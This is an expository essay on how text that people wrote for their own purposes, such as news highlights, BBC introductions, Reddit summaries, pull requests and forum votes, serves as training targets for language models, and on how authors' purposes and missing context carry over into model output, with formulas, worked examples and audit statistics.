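# Found human text as a training target, and the authors' purposes that come with it

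## What found text is and why models are trained on it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from examples, a large share of which people wrote for their own purposes, such as drawing readers to a news story, getting advice from strangers on Reddit, or telling a colleague why a line of code had changed. Machine-learning researchers call such material found text. Using it saves the labour of commissioning examples, but a model that learns to reproduce the text may also reproduce what the writers were trying to do with it.

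In November 2011 CNN reported that an American woman had died aboard the *Veendam*, a cruise ship that had just docked at Rio de Janeiro. Cruise Law News (2011), a website that follows the cruise industry, discussed the story at the time. The article added that 86 passengers had fallen ill earlier in the voyage, and that the ship's doctors described the woman as elderly, with diabetes and hypertension. It came with two bullet points, one about the woman's illnesses and the other about the 86 sick passengers. Neither mentioned that she had died. Readers of the page probably knew that already from the headline or the opening line, so the bullets worked well for them.

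Those bullets are now a training example. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail because both publishers attach summary points to their stories. To test reading comprehension, they blanked out one name at a time in each bullet and had models fill the gap from the article. A year later, Ramesh Nallapati and colleagues, in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), joined each story's bullets in their original order and treated the result as a summary. In the resulting dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, the cruise-ship article is the input a model receives, and the joined bullets are the target it should learn to produce. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, counts 287,113 training pairs in version 3.0.0. The articles average 781 tokens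 (words or pieces of words) and the highlights 56.

Hugging Face's description also classes the dataset's language as "found". The same field for another dataset lists both "crowdsourced" and "found" text, which is roughly the distinction needed here. A found target is text that people wrote for their own purposes and that developers later use as the output a model learns to produce or prefer. An elicited target is text or a judgment that people were asked to produce for training, under instructions. The intended task is what the developers want the model to do, which for CNN/Daily Mail is to condense a long article into a sentence or two. The author's purpose is what the writer of a found target was trying to achieve, and for which reader.

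Researchers also score a model's output against the human text in a dataset. They call this text the reference, whether they use it for training or scoring. The usual score for CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a model's summary shares with the highlights, so a summary of the cruise-ship story gets no credit for the word "died", which isn't in the highlights.

### How a model learns from a target

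Imitation training means training a model to give high probability to the human text paired with each input. The model works through the target one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write $x$ for the input, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns when its adjustable numbers have the values $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

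$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the model gives the next target token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the total loss over many pairs. The cruise-ship target begins with "The", so training on this pair raises the probability of that word and lowers the probability of other openings, such as "An American woman died".

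Nothing in the formula refers to truth or importance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) criticised their own starting point on these grounds. They pointed out that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it rewards a model for putting probability on every human example, including poor ones. They wanted a short summary that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. Reddit users had written the reference summaries for their own posts, without being given that goal.

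Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, uses the same loss. Every token in a web page is a target, and the text before it is the input.

Preference models, also called reward models, learn from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. For an input $x$, a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, the model gives each text a single number $r_\theta$. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use the standard loss, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952:

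$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the first text is preferred. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred text scores 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probability or the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the resulting score is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

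Developers then use the scores to shape the output of a second model, which writes the text. They can train it by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to produce text that scores highly, or they can have it write several candidates and keep the one that scores best. Either way, the preferences of the people who made the comparisons influence the final output. Stiennon and colleagues elicited comparisons by hiring people to compare summaries under detailed instructions. Wang and colleagues took theirs from votes on public forums, so both the answers and the judgments were found, and the voters, like the writers, had their own purposes.

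### Why developers use found text

Models are trained on found text in large part because labelling data by hand takes so much work. Roth (2020), in *Incidental Supervision*, argued that nobody will ever annotate enough data to train all the models people need, and that learning should rely on signals that exist independently of the task. In one of Roth's examples, Wikipedia editors link the word "Clinton" to the page about the right Clinton so that readers can click through, and a model can learn from those links to tell one Clinton from another without further labelling. Roth considered crowdsourcing unrealistic where a single annotation takes an expert five minutes. At that pace, writing one new reference summary for each training article in CNN/Daily Mail would take about 24,000 hours.

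Developers don't pay anyone to write found text, but they may have to discard most of what they collect. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16.4 million pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, with a description, which the program's maintainers accept or refuse. A quarter of the pull requests showed signs of automated accounts, nearly as many had never been accepted, and 38% did not touch the main source code. After filtering, 18.59% remained. That is still over three million examples, and this quantity is the other attraction of found text.

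Found text is available at a scale that is hard to get any other way. Datasets for reading comprehension held hundreds of examples before Hermann and colleagues built one with about a million. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 elicited comparisons, a large collection for 2020, while Wang and colleagues extracted about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

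A maintainer who accepts a pull request also has a stake in the decision, because they have to live with the code, whereas a paid rater can forget a comparison as soon as it is finished. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts from similar decisions: papers accepted, patents granted, stories picked for a magazine, and jokes upvoted. They describe these judgments as "found rather than elicited", and argue that newcomers to a field also learn its norms by watching what gets accepted and what wins prizes.

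Found text has the advantage that its writers had something at stake, but those stakes concerned them and their readers. A CNN editor has reason to care whether people read on, and no reason to repeat in a bullet what the headline already says. Elicited data gives developers more control because they can instruct the people producing it, which they can't do with people who wrote Reddit posts in 2012. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement, until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

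### Authors, readers and purposes

The table sets out eight kinds of found target. The purposes are the usual ones for each setting, and individual authors will differ.

| Artifact | Author | Reader addressed | Likely purpose | Task it has been used to teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") | The person who wrote the post | Forum users scrolling past | Get a reply or sympathy from people who will not read the whole post | Summarising a document |
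| Headline | Journalist or editor | Someone deciding what to read | Win attention and signal the topic | One-sentence summarisation |
| News highlight | Journalist or editor | Someone already on the article's page | Offer the main points, or a reason to read on | Summarising in several sentences |
| Radiology report | Radiologist | The doctor who ordered the scan | Answer a clinical question, often against earlier scans | Describing a medical image |
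| Edit summary | Wikipedia editor | Other editors watching the page | Account for a change and head off a dispute | Describing or classifying an edit |
| Commit message | Programmer | Reviewers and future maintainers | Record what changed, and sometimes why | Describing a code change, or editing code on request |
| Forum answer | Volunteer | The person asking, and later visitors | Solve the problem, and perhaps gain standing | Answering questions at length |
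| Vote | Forum reader | The community and the site's ranking | Reward what was useful, funny or agreeable | Scoring answers in a preference model |

Much of the mismatch starts in the third column. Zhu and colleagues found that programmers often describe a pull request with little more than "Fixes #123", a pointer to a numbered problem report. A coworker can open that report, but a model trained on the description alone cannot, so Zhu and colleagues added the linked reports to the input. *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026) applies a similar idea to commit messages, with a dataset that matches each commit to its problem report. Assumed context is information like this, which the author or reader had but the model's developers do not give it. A reference that draws on assumed context may have unsupported content, meaning statements that the input neither contains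 nor implies, whether or not they are true.

Carry-over occurs when a model's output contains a pattern that served the author's purpose and not the intended task. Stiennon and colleagues print a possible example. A young man asks Reddit for advice before a first date at the beach, and his TL;DR ends by asking what to bring and what to do. Their imitation-trained model, given the post, wrote a summary that ends with much the same questions, in the first person. The example is ambiguous because the post also contains the request, which a faithful summary should report. But the model's summary asks its own reader for advice, as the poster did, rather than reporting that he wanted it.

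To find out how common such faults are in the references themselves, researchers run a dataset audit, in which people inspect a sample and record how often defined faults occur. In an early audit, which Hugging Face cites, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined 100 of the fill-in-the-gap questions made from CNN and Daily Mail bullets. They judged that 25 were hard even for humans to answer correctly, because of ambiguity and errors in matching names to people.

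### Found targets in 2025 and 2026

Summarisation, where this history began, has moved furthest from found targets. Developers now seldom train a summariser on scraped references alone, largely because models write better summaries. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) cite several comparisons in which human reviewers generally preferred model-written summaries to the references in well-known datasets. They therefore kept the documents from CNN/Daily Mail and two other collections but replaced the human summaries, which in CNN/Daily Mail were journalists' bullet points, with new ones written by four language models. A fifth model marked the passages in the new summaries that did not match the source.

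Pretraining still relies on found text. General web pages, mainly from the public archive Common Crawl, make up the core of the corpus in *daVinci-LLM* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a later, more selective training stage of 100 billion tokens included 22.5% Common Crawl pages, 10% code, and 5.9% synthetic question-and-answer cards made from Reddit. The Reddit text was rewritten before it became a training target, and it is unclear how much of the original author's purpose survives such rewriting.

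For code, model developers have, if anything, become more interested in the by-products of other people's work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of fresh GitHub code among its pretraining data. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all the software-engineering data comes from problem reports, pull requests and commit histories in real repositories. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a corpus in which pull requests are joined to the discussions around them and also converted into synthetic tasks.

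*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives the fullest account. The models were trained on a blend in which 12.1 million pull requests and their linked problem reports supplied 40.8% of the tokens. The model receives the state of the project and learns to reconstruct the change a programmer submitted. Singhal and colleagues leave hashes, timestamps and similar clutter out of the loss, so the model reads those tokens without learning to produce them.

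The found portion is large, but how much it helps is less clear. In an early experiment, Singhal and colleagues put each model through the same further training and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The starting model solved 59.7%. A version with extra training on natural data alone solved 60.5%, and one also trained on recorded sessions of AI agents at work solved 63.5%. They still kept natural data as the large majority of the blend, citing benefits on other measures and a worry that too many agent sessions would leave less room for later reinforcement learning.

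Preference data is the other place where found targets are still used in large numbers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses Stanford Human Preferences, a set of 385,000 preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. A training mix described in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) includes 93,301 pairs from the same source, about 12% of the total, alongside comparisons by hired annotators and GPT-4. *PrefPalette* (2025) draws about 6.8 million pairs from Reddit upvotes. Wang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, added their vote-trained preference model to the company's internal training process and report gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations.

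## How an author's purpose can pass into a model

A CNN editor's aims never reach a model directly. If they affect the model at all, they do so through the text of the bullet points. The argument that this happens has four premises:

1. The author wrote the text for some purpose other than the intended task. CNN's editors wrote bullets for people who had probably seen the headline.
2. That purpose left regular patterns in the text. Bullets that sit under a headline tend not to repeat it.
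3. Imitation training rewards every pattern that a model can predict, whatever produced it.
4. The pattern is unwanted in use. Someone who asks for a summary of the cruise-ship story wants to know that a passenger died.

Where all four hold, carry-over occurs. The claim about imitation training is mostly mathematical. A dataset audit can show whether the pattern exists, and a model's users can say whether they mind it.

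### What imitation training aims at

Imagine a model with unlimited training data and no limit on the probabilities it can represent. The prediction that gives it the lowest loss is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{g} p(y \mid x, c, g)\; p(c, g \mid x)$$

As before, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the target text. The assumed context, such as a headline, is $c$, and the author's purpose is $g$. The term $p(c, g \mid x)$ is the share of texts paired with $x$ in the dataset that were written with context $c$ and purpose $g$. The term $p(y \mid x, c, g)$ is the chance that an author with that context and purpose writes $y$. The sums run over every combination, so the best prediction is an average over kinds of author, weighted by how common each kind is. Neither $c$ nor $g$ appears on the left-hand side, because the model is given neither.

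*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for dialogue, with one hidden variable covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers the simpler case in which every author is equally likely to have written each example. In that case, the lowest-loss prediction is the plain average of the authors' distributions, and it can never score better than the best author.

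A single yes-or-no choice shows how the loss holds a model to the average. Suppose 40% of targets leave out the main fact, and let $m$ be the probability that the model gives to leaving it out. The average loss from this choice is

$$-0.4 \log m - 0.6 \log (1-m)$$

The loss is lowest at $m = 0.4$, where it equals 0.67. A more careful model that gave omission a probability of only 10% would have a loss of 0.98, so training on these targets would push it towards the authors' higher rate.

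### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose half of all highlights rely on the title to carry the main fact, and 80% of those omit it. The other half always include it. If nothing in the article shows which kind of highlight goes with it, then

$$p(\text{omit} \mid x) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.4$$

A model that samples faithfully, producing each output as often as its probability dictates, omits the main fact from 40% of its summaries.

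Developers often choose not to sample this way. They adjust the temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the likelier outputs, and as $T$ approaches 0 the model always gives the likeliest one. Stiennon and colleagues used $T = 0$ for every model in their final human evaluations because it worked better than the other settings they tried.

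The table applies three temperatures to the invented numbers, treating the omission as a single choice.

| Highlights that rely on the title | Can the model tell which they are? | Omissions at $T=1$ | At $T=0.5$ | Likeliest output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 70% | No | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| 50% | Yes | 40% | 47% | 50% |

A model that always takes the likeliest output never omits the main fact when 40% of highlights omit it, but always omits it when 56% do. In the bottom row, the model can tell from the article, perhaps from the publisher's style, which highlights rely on the title, and the likeliest output omits the main fact for all of those articles. So a model that is better at inferring the kind of author can show more of an unwanted habit.

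Real text is more complicated because a model generates specific words, and the same pattern can be worded in many ways. If the editors who omit the main fact all use one stock phrase, while the others state it in hundreds of ways, the most likely single text may omit the fact even though most highlights include it.

Machine translation can amplify the more common patterns in its training data. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sentence. In translations from German to English, sampling recovered 35% of the places where the human translation had "she", and beam search recovered 4%. The comparison is imperfect because they had stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data, to match the two systems on overall translation score. But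 with fully trained models, they found that beam search still favoured whichever gender's pronouns were more common in the training data. In German, feminine pronouns were more common because "sie" also means "they" and "you", and beam search raised their share.

A model can also pick up conversational habits from the people who wrote its training text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, crowdworkers chat about a topic, and one of them receives a relevant passage to draw on. Their replies were elicited for the dataset, but the workers still brought the ordinary aims of small talk with them. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 replies, and 62% contained something that the passage didn't support. About half of the unsupported replies were opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The researchers then trained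 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the conversations, and 81.2% of its replies contained unsupported content. One possible reason for the increase is that they had set it to sample only from the most likely words, those that together held 60% of the probability. They list several other possible reasons and leave the question open. Another model, which used control codes to steer it towards the passage, gave unsupported content in 36% of its replies, but many of its replies copied the passage and did not fit the conversation.

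### Four faults that pass for noise

Researchers often group all the defects of found targets under one name. For instance, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write of "noises or artifacts of the training data" in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Such names cover at least four different faults, and collecting more data, the usual remedy, affects them differently.

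| Fault | How it might look in a news highlight | Would more data from the same source cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An editor mistypes a passenger's age | Yes, if mistakes are independent and the model gives its likeliest output |
| Assumed context | A bullet uses a name that only the headline explains | No, unless the new data includes the headline |
| Author's purpose | A bullet leaves out the death so as not to repeat the headline | No |
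| Selection | The publisher deletes stories that few people read, along with their highlights | No, if the new data passed through the same filter |

Random errors cancel out because people make different ones. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated writers. Each writer had only 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes about the rest. GPT-2, trained on what they wrote, answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely output, because the writers agreed on the truth more often than on any particular mistake. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in chess. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when its temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did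 not surpass them, which they link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

This cancelling doesn't happen when writers share the same tendency. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them can be wrong. Editors in one newsroom, writing for the same page layout, have much more in common than that. In the invented example, an estimate of the 40% omission rate from 100 highlights would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With all the training pairs in CNN/Daily Mail, it would be off by less than a tenth of a point, so the model would learn the habit more exactly. Data from other authors could help, but only by changing the mixture, for example by adding people who wrote their summaries for readers without the article.

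With assumed context, the trouble is that the author could see something the model can't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from DeepMind, reduce this to two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, can predict only that each box has an even chance:

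$$P(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $a$ is the box that the expert opens and $\theta$ is the location of the prize. As a prediction this is the best available. As a way of choosing boxes it gets the frog half the time, and a million more demonstrations would only confirm the one-half. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes the same averaging for imitators in general.

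Ortega and colleagues found a further problem, which arises because the model's random choice of box becomes part of the input for its next prediction. In the training data, whoever opened box 1 found the prize in it, so after picking box 1, the model predicts the prize with certainty. Similarly, a model writing a summary could guess a date and then treat it as settled for the rest of the text.

Context and purpose often act together, and both probably help explain why the cruise-ship bullets leave out the death. If developers add headlines to the input, a model can copy a name that appears only in the headline instead of guessing it. The omission is harder to fix this way, because a model trained on headlines, articles and highlights together could learn more precisely when to leave out the main fact.

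Selection can distort a dataset even if every author in it was doing the intended task. Kang and colleagues state that the model's prediction approaches what people write only if the corpus is representative of it. Suppose half of all forum answers admit some uncertainty, and those answers are half as likely to survive on the site. They would then make up a third of what a scraper finds, and a model trained on the surviving answers would sound more certain than the original answers did overall. Developers also select data. Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, partly by requiring a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They limited length so that it would not affect quality judgments, but the limit also determined how long the imitation-trained model's summaries would be.

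Writers' selection of topics is sometimes useful to a model. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could outperform all its simulated writers when each wrote mostly about what they knew, as lawyers comment on questions of law more than other people do.

### Objections to the four premises

An author's purpose may match the intended task, or the text may have no human author. A volunteer who answers a programming question mainly wants to solve the problem, and a developer who trains a model on the answer wants much the same. Automated accounts write some pull requests, and their text reflects a programmer's purpose only indirectly. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each kind of found target, and sometimes for each part of a text, because a forum answer can solve the problem in its first paragraph and show off in its second.

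It is also hard to tell what caused a pattern in the text. A bullet might leave out the main fact because of the headline, a wish to make people read on, or a limit on length. Many combinations of $p(y \mid x, c, g)$ and $p(c, g \mid x)$ produce the same $p(y \mid x)$. The model learns the pattern either way, but an audit of the text alone cannot establish that the author's purpose caused it.

Imitation training rewards an ideal model for learning every predictable pattern, but the reward can be tiny. If a model would otherwise guess that a habit occurs 50% of the time, learning that the true rate is 40% lowers the average loss by 0.02 per summary, while learning that it is 95% lowers the loss by 0.49. A model with limited capacity might never pick up the 40% habit, so habits should carry over most often where authors are most uniform.

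Most developers also train their models beyond imitation. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems whose solutions came in different formats, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. One model at first wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to the rarer format, which was right more often. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of training data in the more common format, the model settled on that format instead, and its accuracy fell. In these experiments, models usually came to favor the format that earned more reward over the more frequent one, but not always. Language models wrote the solutions, so the experiment is evidence about the mechanism but not about human authors. Reinforcement learning would also put no such pressure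 on a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

Later training that targets a fault may correct it easily. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) considers a model that learned from actions without seeing the information behind them. Retraining the model on examples that include this information removes the error, and it takes relatively little data because the model has already learned the structure of the task. On that view, found text can still be a good starting point, provided that better examples follow.

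Finally, some patterns are welcome. Maynez and colleagues studied the one-sentence introductions that BBC journalists write for their articles, which often include background facts missing from the article. They argue that such additions are acceptable when they are true, and that a good sports report will reflect knowledge of the game. A journalist who adds a fact usually knows it, so the addition can help readers. But more than 90% of the unsupported additions by the most faithful model they tested were wrong, so a model that learns the same habit can mislead readers.

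### Can a model infer the purpose and set it aside?

The most serious objection is that a capable model may learn to recognise an author's purpose and then be influenced by it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is the standard statement of this view. Andreas argues that when a language model predicts the next word, it sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. This representation then influences what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

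The paper describes how a training corpus arises. A population supplies an author with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. The author forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$. Only the utterances end up in the corpus, so a language model is a smoothed version of their overall distribution, $p(U)$. This is the mixture formula again, with the author's state hidden. Andreas grants that this is a simplification, since real corpora also include text written with no particular intention and text from automated processes.

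To show what a model can recover from such a corpus, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten statements by a single author, whose type was not labelled. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and found that it wrote like individual authors. About a third of its articles fitted the first set of beliefs and a third fitted the second. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set that state to the average for authors who held the first set of beliefs, 89% of the output agreed with that set. The network had learned to track the type of author without being given it, because doing so made the next statement easier to predict.

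For real text, Andreas draws on earlier experiments. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and one unit came to track whether a review was positive, matching ratings with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested a model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell to under 20% with one full of conspiracy theories, though neither prompt contained facts about the test questions.

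If models can separate purposes like this, carry-over is avoidable. Developers want a particular purpose, $g^*$, such as summarising a document for someone who will never see it. A prompt that makes $g^*$ clear should move the model away from the average over all authors and towards $p(y \mid x, g^*)$. The variety of purposes in found text would then be an advantage, because it lets a model learn to tell them apart.

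Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, update this view for AI assistants. They argue that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, and that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model has learned to simulate. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still calls the underlying idea a hypothesis, and raises the worry that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values nobody intended. Some direct evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), whose experiments found that training on stories about human characters can pass the characters' traits to the assistant.

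The objection is strongest when a prompt makes the purpose plain and the training data contains contrasting examples. Pretraining data has plenty of contrast, but a dataset made entirely of news highlights has much less, and a model trained on nothing else could learn that all summaries read like news highlights. In the toy encyclopedia, the network could distinguish the authors because their articles differed. Andreas also warns that hidden causes are difficult to infer from text and that training often settles on the wrong ones, but suggests that annotating even a few documents with their authors' goals might help. Telling a model where each text came from is a related remedy. The Professor Smith prompt helped, but 42% of the answers were still untruthful. The models tested are now several generations old.

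A prompt can also point to the wrong author. Maynez and colleagues describe getting a summary from a GPT model by putting "TL;DR" after the document. Those letters point to Reddit users summarising their own posts, often hoping for a reply. The better a model is at inferring authors, the more closely it is likely to imitate these users.

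## Facts the author had and the model does not

CNN's bullets on a cruise-ship story left out a passenger's death, which readers had probably seen in the headline. Writers often skip what their readers already know, and a model trained on their text learns to leave out important facts. Writers also sometimes mention things they know that the rest of the text doesn't explain, such as a politician's first name or how a patient's lungs looked last month. From these examples, the model learns to state facts it has no way of knowing.

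Both effects appear in news highlights, and the second is very common in BBC introductions and radiology reports. Most of the evidence comes from people counting faults, but in radiology several groups also changed the training data and looked at what happened to the model.

### Highlights without a headline

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To see how well the skill transferred to news, they asked labellers to rate summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7. The CNN/Daily Mail highlights averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, averaged 6.23. Length explained much of the gap, since the three sentences averaged 475 characters and the highlights 314. After a statistical adjustment for length, the copied sentences still scored 5.68.

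The researchers went through 143 of the comparisons themselves to check whether the labellers had made mistakes. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points above the highlights. The highlights won by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 losing highlights, 13 left out one of the article's key points. The researchers attribute this to journalists often writing highlights for someone who has already seen the title, which the dataset does not include. Ten of the 20 contained information that was not in the article, which looked made up to the labellers. At least three highlights had both faults, since the two counts add up to 23.

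These 20 cases had a large effect on the average. Without them, the highlights would have gained about half a point on the copied sentences. But they are a poor guide to how common the faults are, because the researchers give these counts only for the worst losses, and the other 123 may include milder cases. The explanation about titles is also a judgment from reading the examples. Researchers could test it directly by showing labellers the headline along with the highlights and seeing whether the ratings recover.

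The faults carried over less than one might expect. T5, a Google model trained on the highlights, scored 5.92, better than the highlights themselves, with summaries of almost the same length. It did this largely by copying. About 69% of the word pairs in its summaries also appeared in the article in the same order, compared with 37% for the highlights. A model that mostly copies can't add much that is missing from the article, and news stories tend to put the main point near the top. OpenAI's model trained on the highlights scored 5.40, slightly below them, so T5's result may not be typical.

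### Introductions detached from BBC articles

The XSum dataset (short for "extreme summarisation") pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the sentence that a journalist wrote to introduce each one. The introduction and the article appear together on the BBC's website, so a journalist who gives someone's full name or the year of an election in the introduction has less need to repeat it below. XSum uses the introduction as the target and the rest of the article as the input, so a model may have to produce details that its input doesn't contain.

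Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens. They picked 500 articles at random from the test portion and collected five summaries of each: the journalist's introduction and the output of four models trained on XSum. Three annotators, who had practised in two pilot studies, compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any words the article did not support. They also recorded whether the marked words misused material from the article or added something from outside it. A summary counts in the table only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

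| Summary by | Misuses the article | Adds to the article | Either fault | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |

For the last column, annotators checked the models' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google, which produced the figure of over 90% false additions. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed, but a less strict rule probably wouldn't close so large a gap. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. That is a reasonable assumption about BBC staff writing up their own stories, but it means that only the models' side of the comparison was measured.

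One of the articles is about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. The journalist knew the election was in 2016 and put the year in the introduction, but the article never mentions it, so a model has to guess, as with the prize and the frog. A GPT model trained on XSum correctly wrote "2016", but in the same sentence it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was trying to become Labour's candidate. PtGen wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the model may have filled in the most likely first name for someone in that job.

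The models' rates of unsupported content, 73% to 79%, are close to the journalists' 76.9%, but these totals combine different mixtures of faults, so their similarity is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems. The models misused the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of the document, and added outside material somewhat less often. All four models also learned from the same introductions, with no model trained on cleaner targets for comparison. BertS2S, which started from a network pretrained on other text, was the most faithful and the most often correct, so pretraining also matters.

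### Why the usual score misses the problem

Because ROUGE counts only the overlap between a summary and the reference, it does not consult the article at all. For ROUGE-1, let $P$ be the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. The score is

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

usually multiplied by 100. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order.

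PtGen's sentence about Nigel Goldsmith also calls him the new mayor of London, months before the election. It scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, while the best model in the comparison averaged 38.4 across the 500 articles. The sentence scored well because it had the right topic and many of the right words.

Maynez and colleagues compared the scores with the annotators' judgments using Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The three versions of ROUGE had correlations with faithfulness between 0.16 and 0.20, while a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 0.43. When the researchers used this classifier to choose among the four models' summaries of each article, the faithful share rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, and the ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the other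 three models had lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S. But when a reference is full of outside details, ROUGE also rewards lucky guesses. A model that writes "2016" gains a matching word even if it had no basis for the date, and would gain nothing by leaving the year out.

### A second audit with a lower figure

Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 examples each from XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and Gigaword, which pairs short news passages with headlines. They gave each example one of six labels. Three were for faults in the reference: it was incomplete or irrelevant, it named something absent from the input, or it relied on an idea absent from the input. The other three were for sound references, according to whether they copied the input, reworded it or drew inferences from it. The table combines some of the labels.

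| Dataset | Average words in input and target | Faulty | Copied | Reworded or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 31 and 8 | 44.5% | 24.5% | 31% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 691 and 51 | 18% | 18% | 64% |
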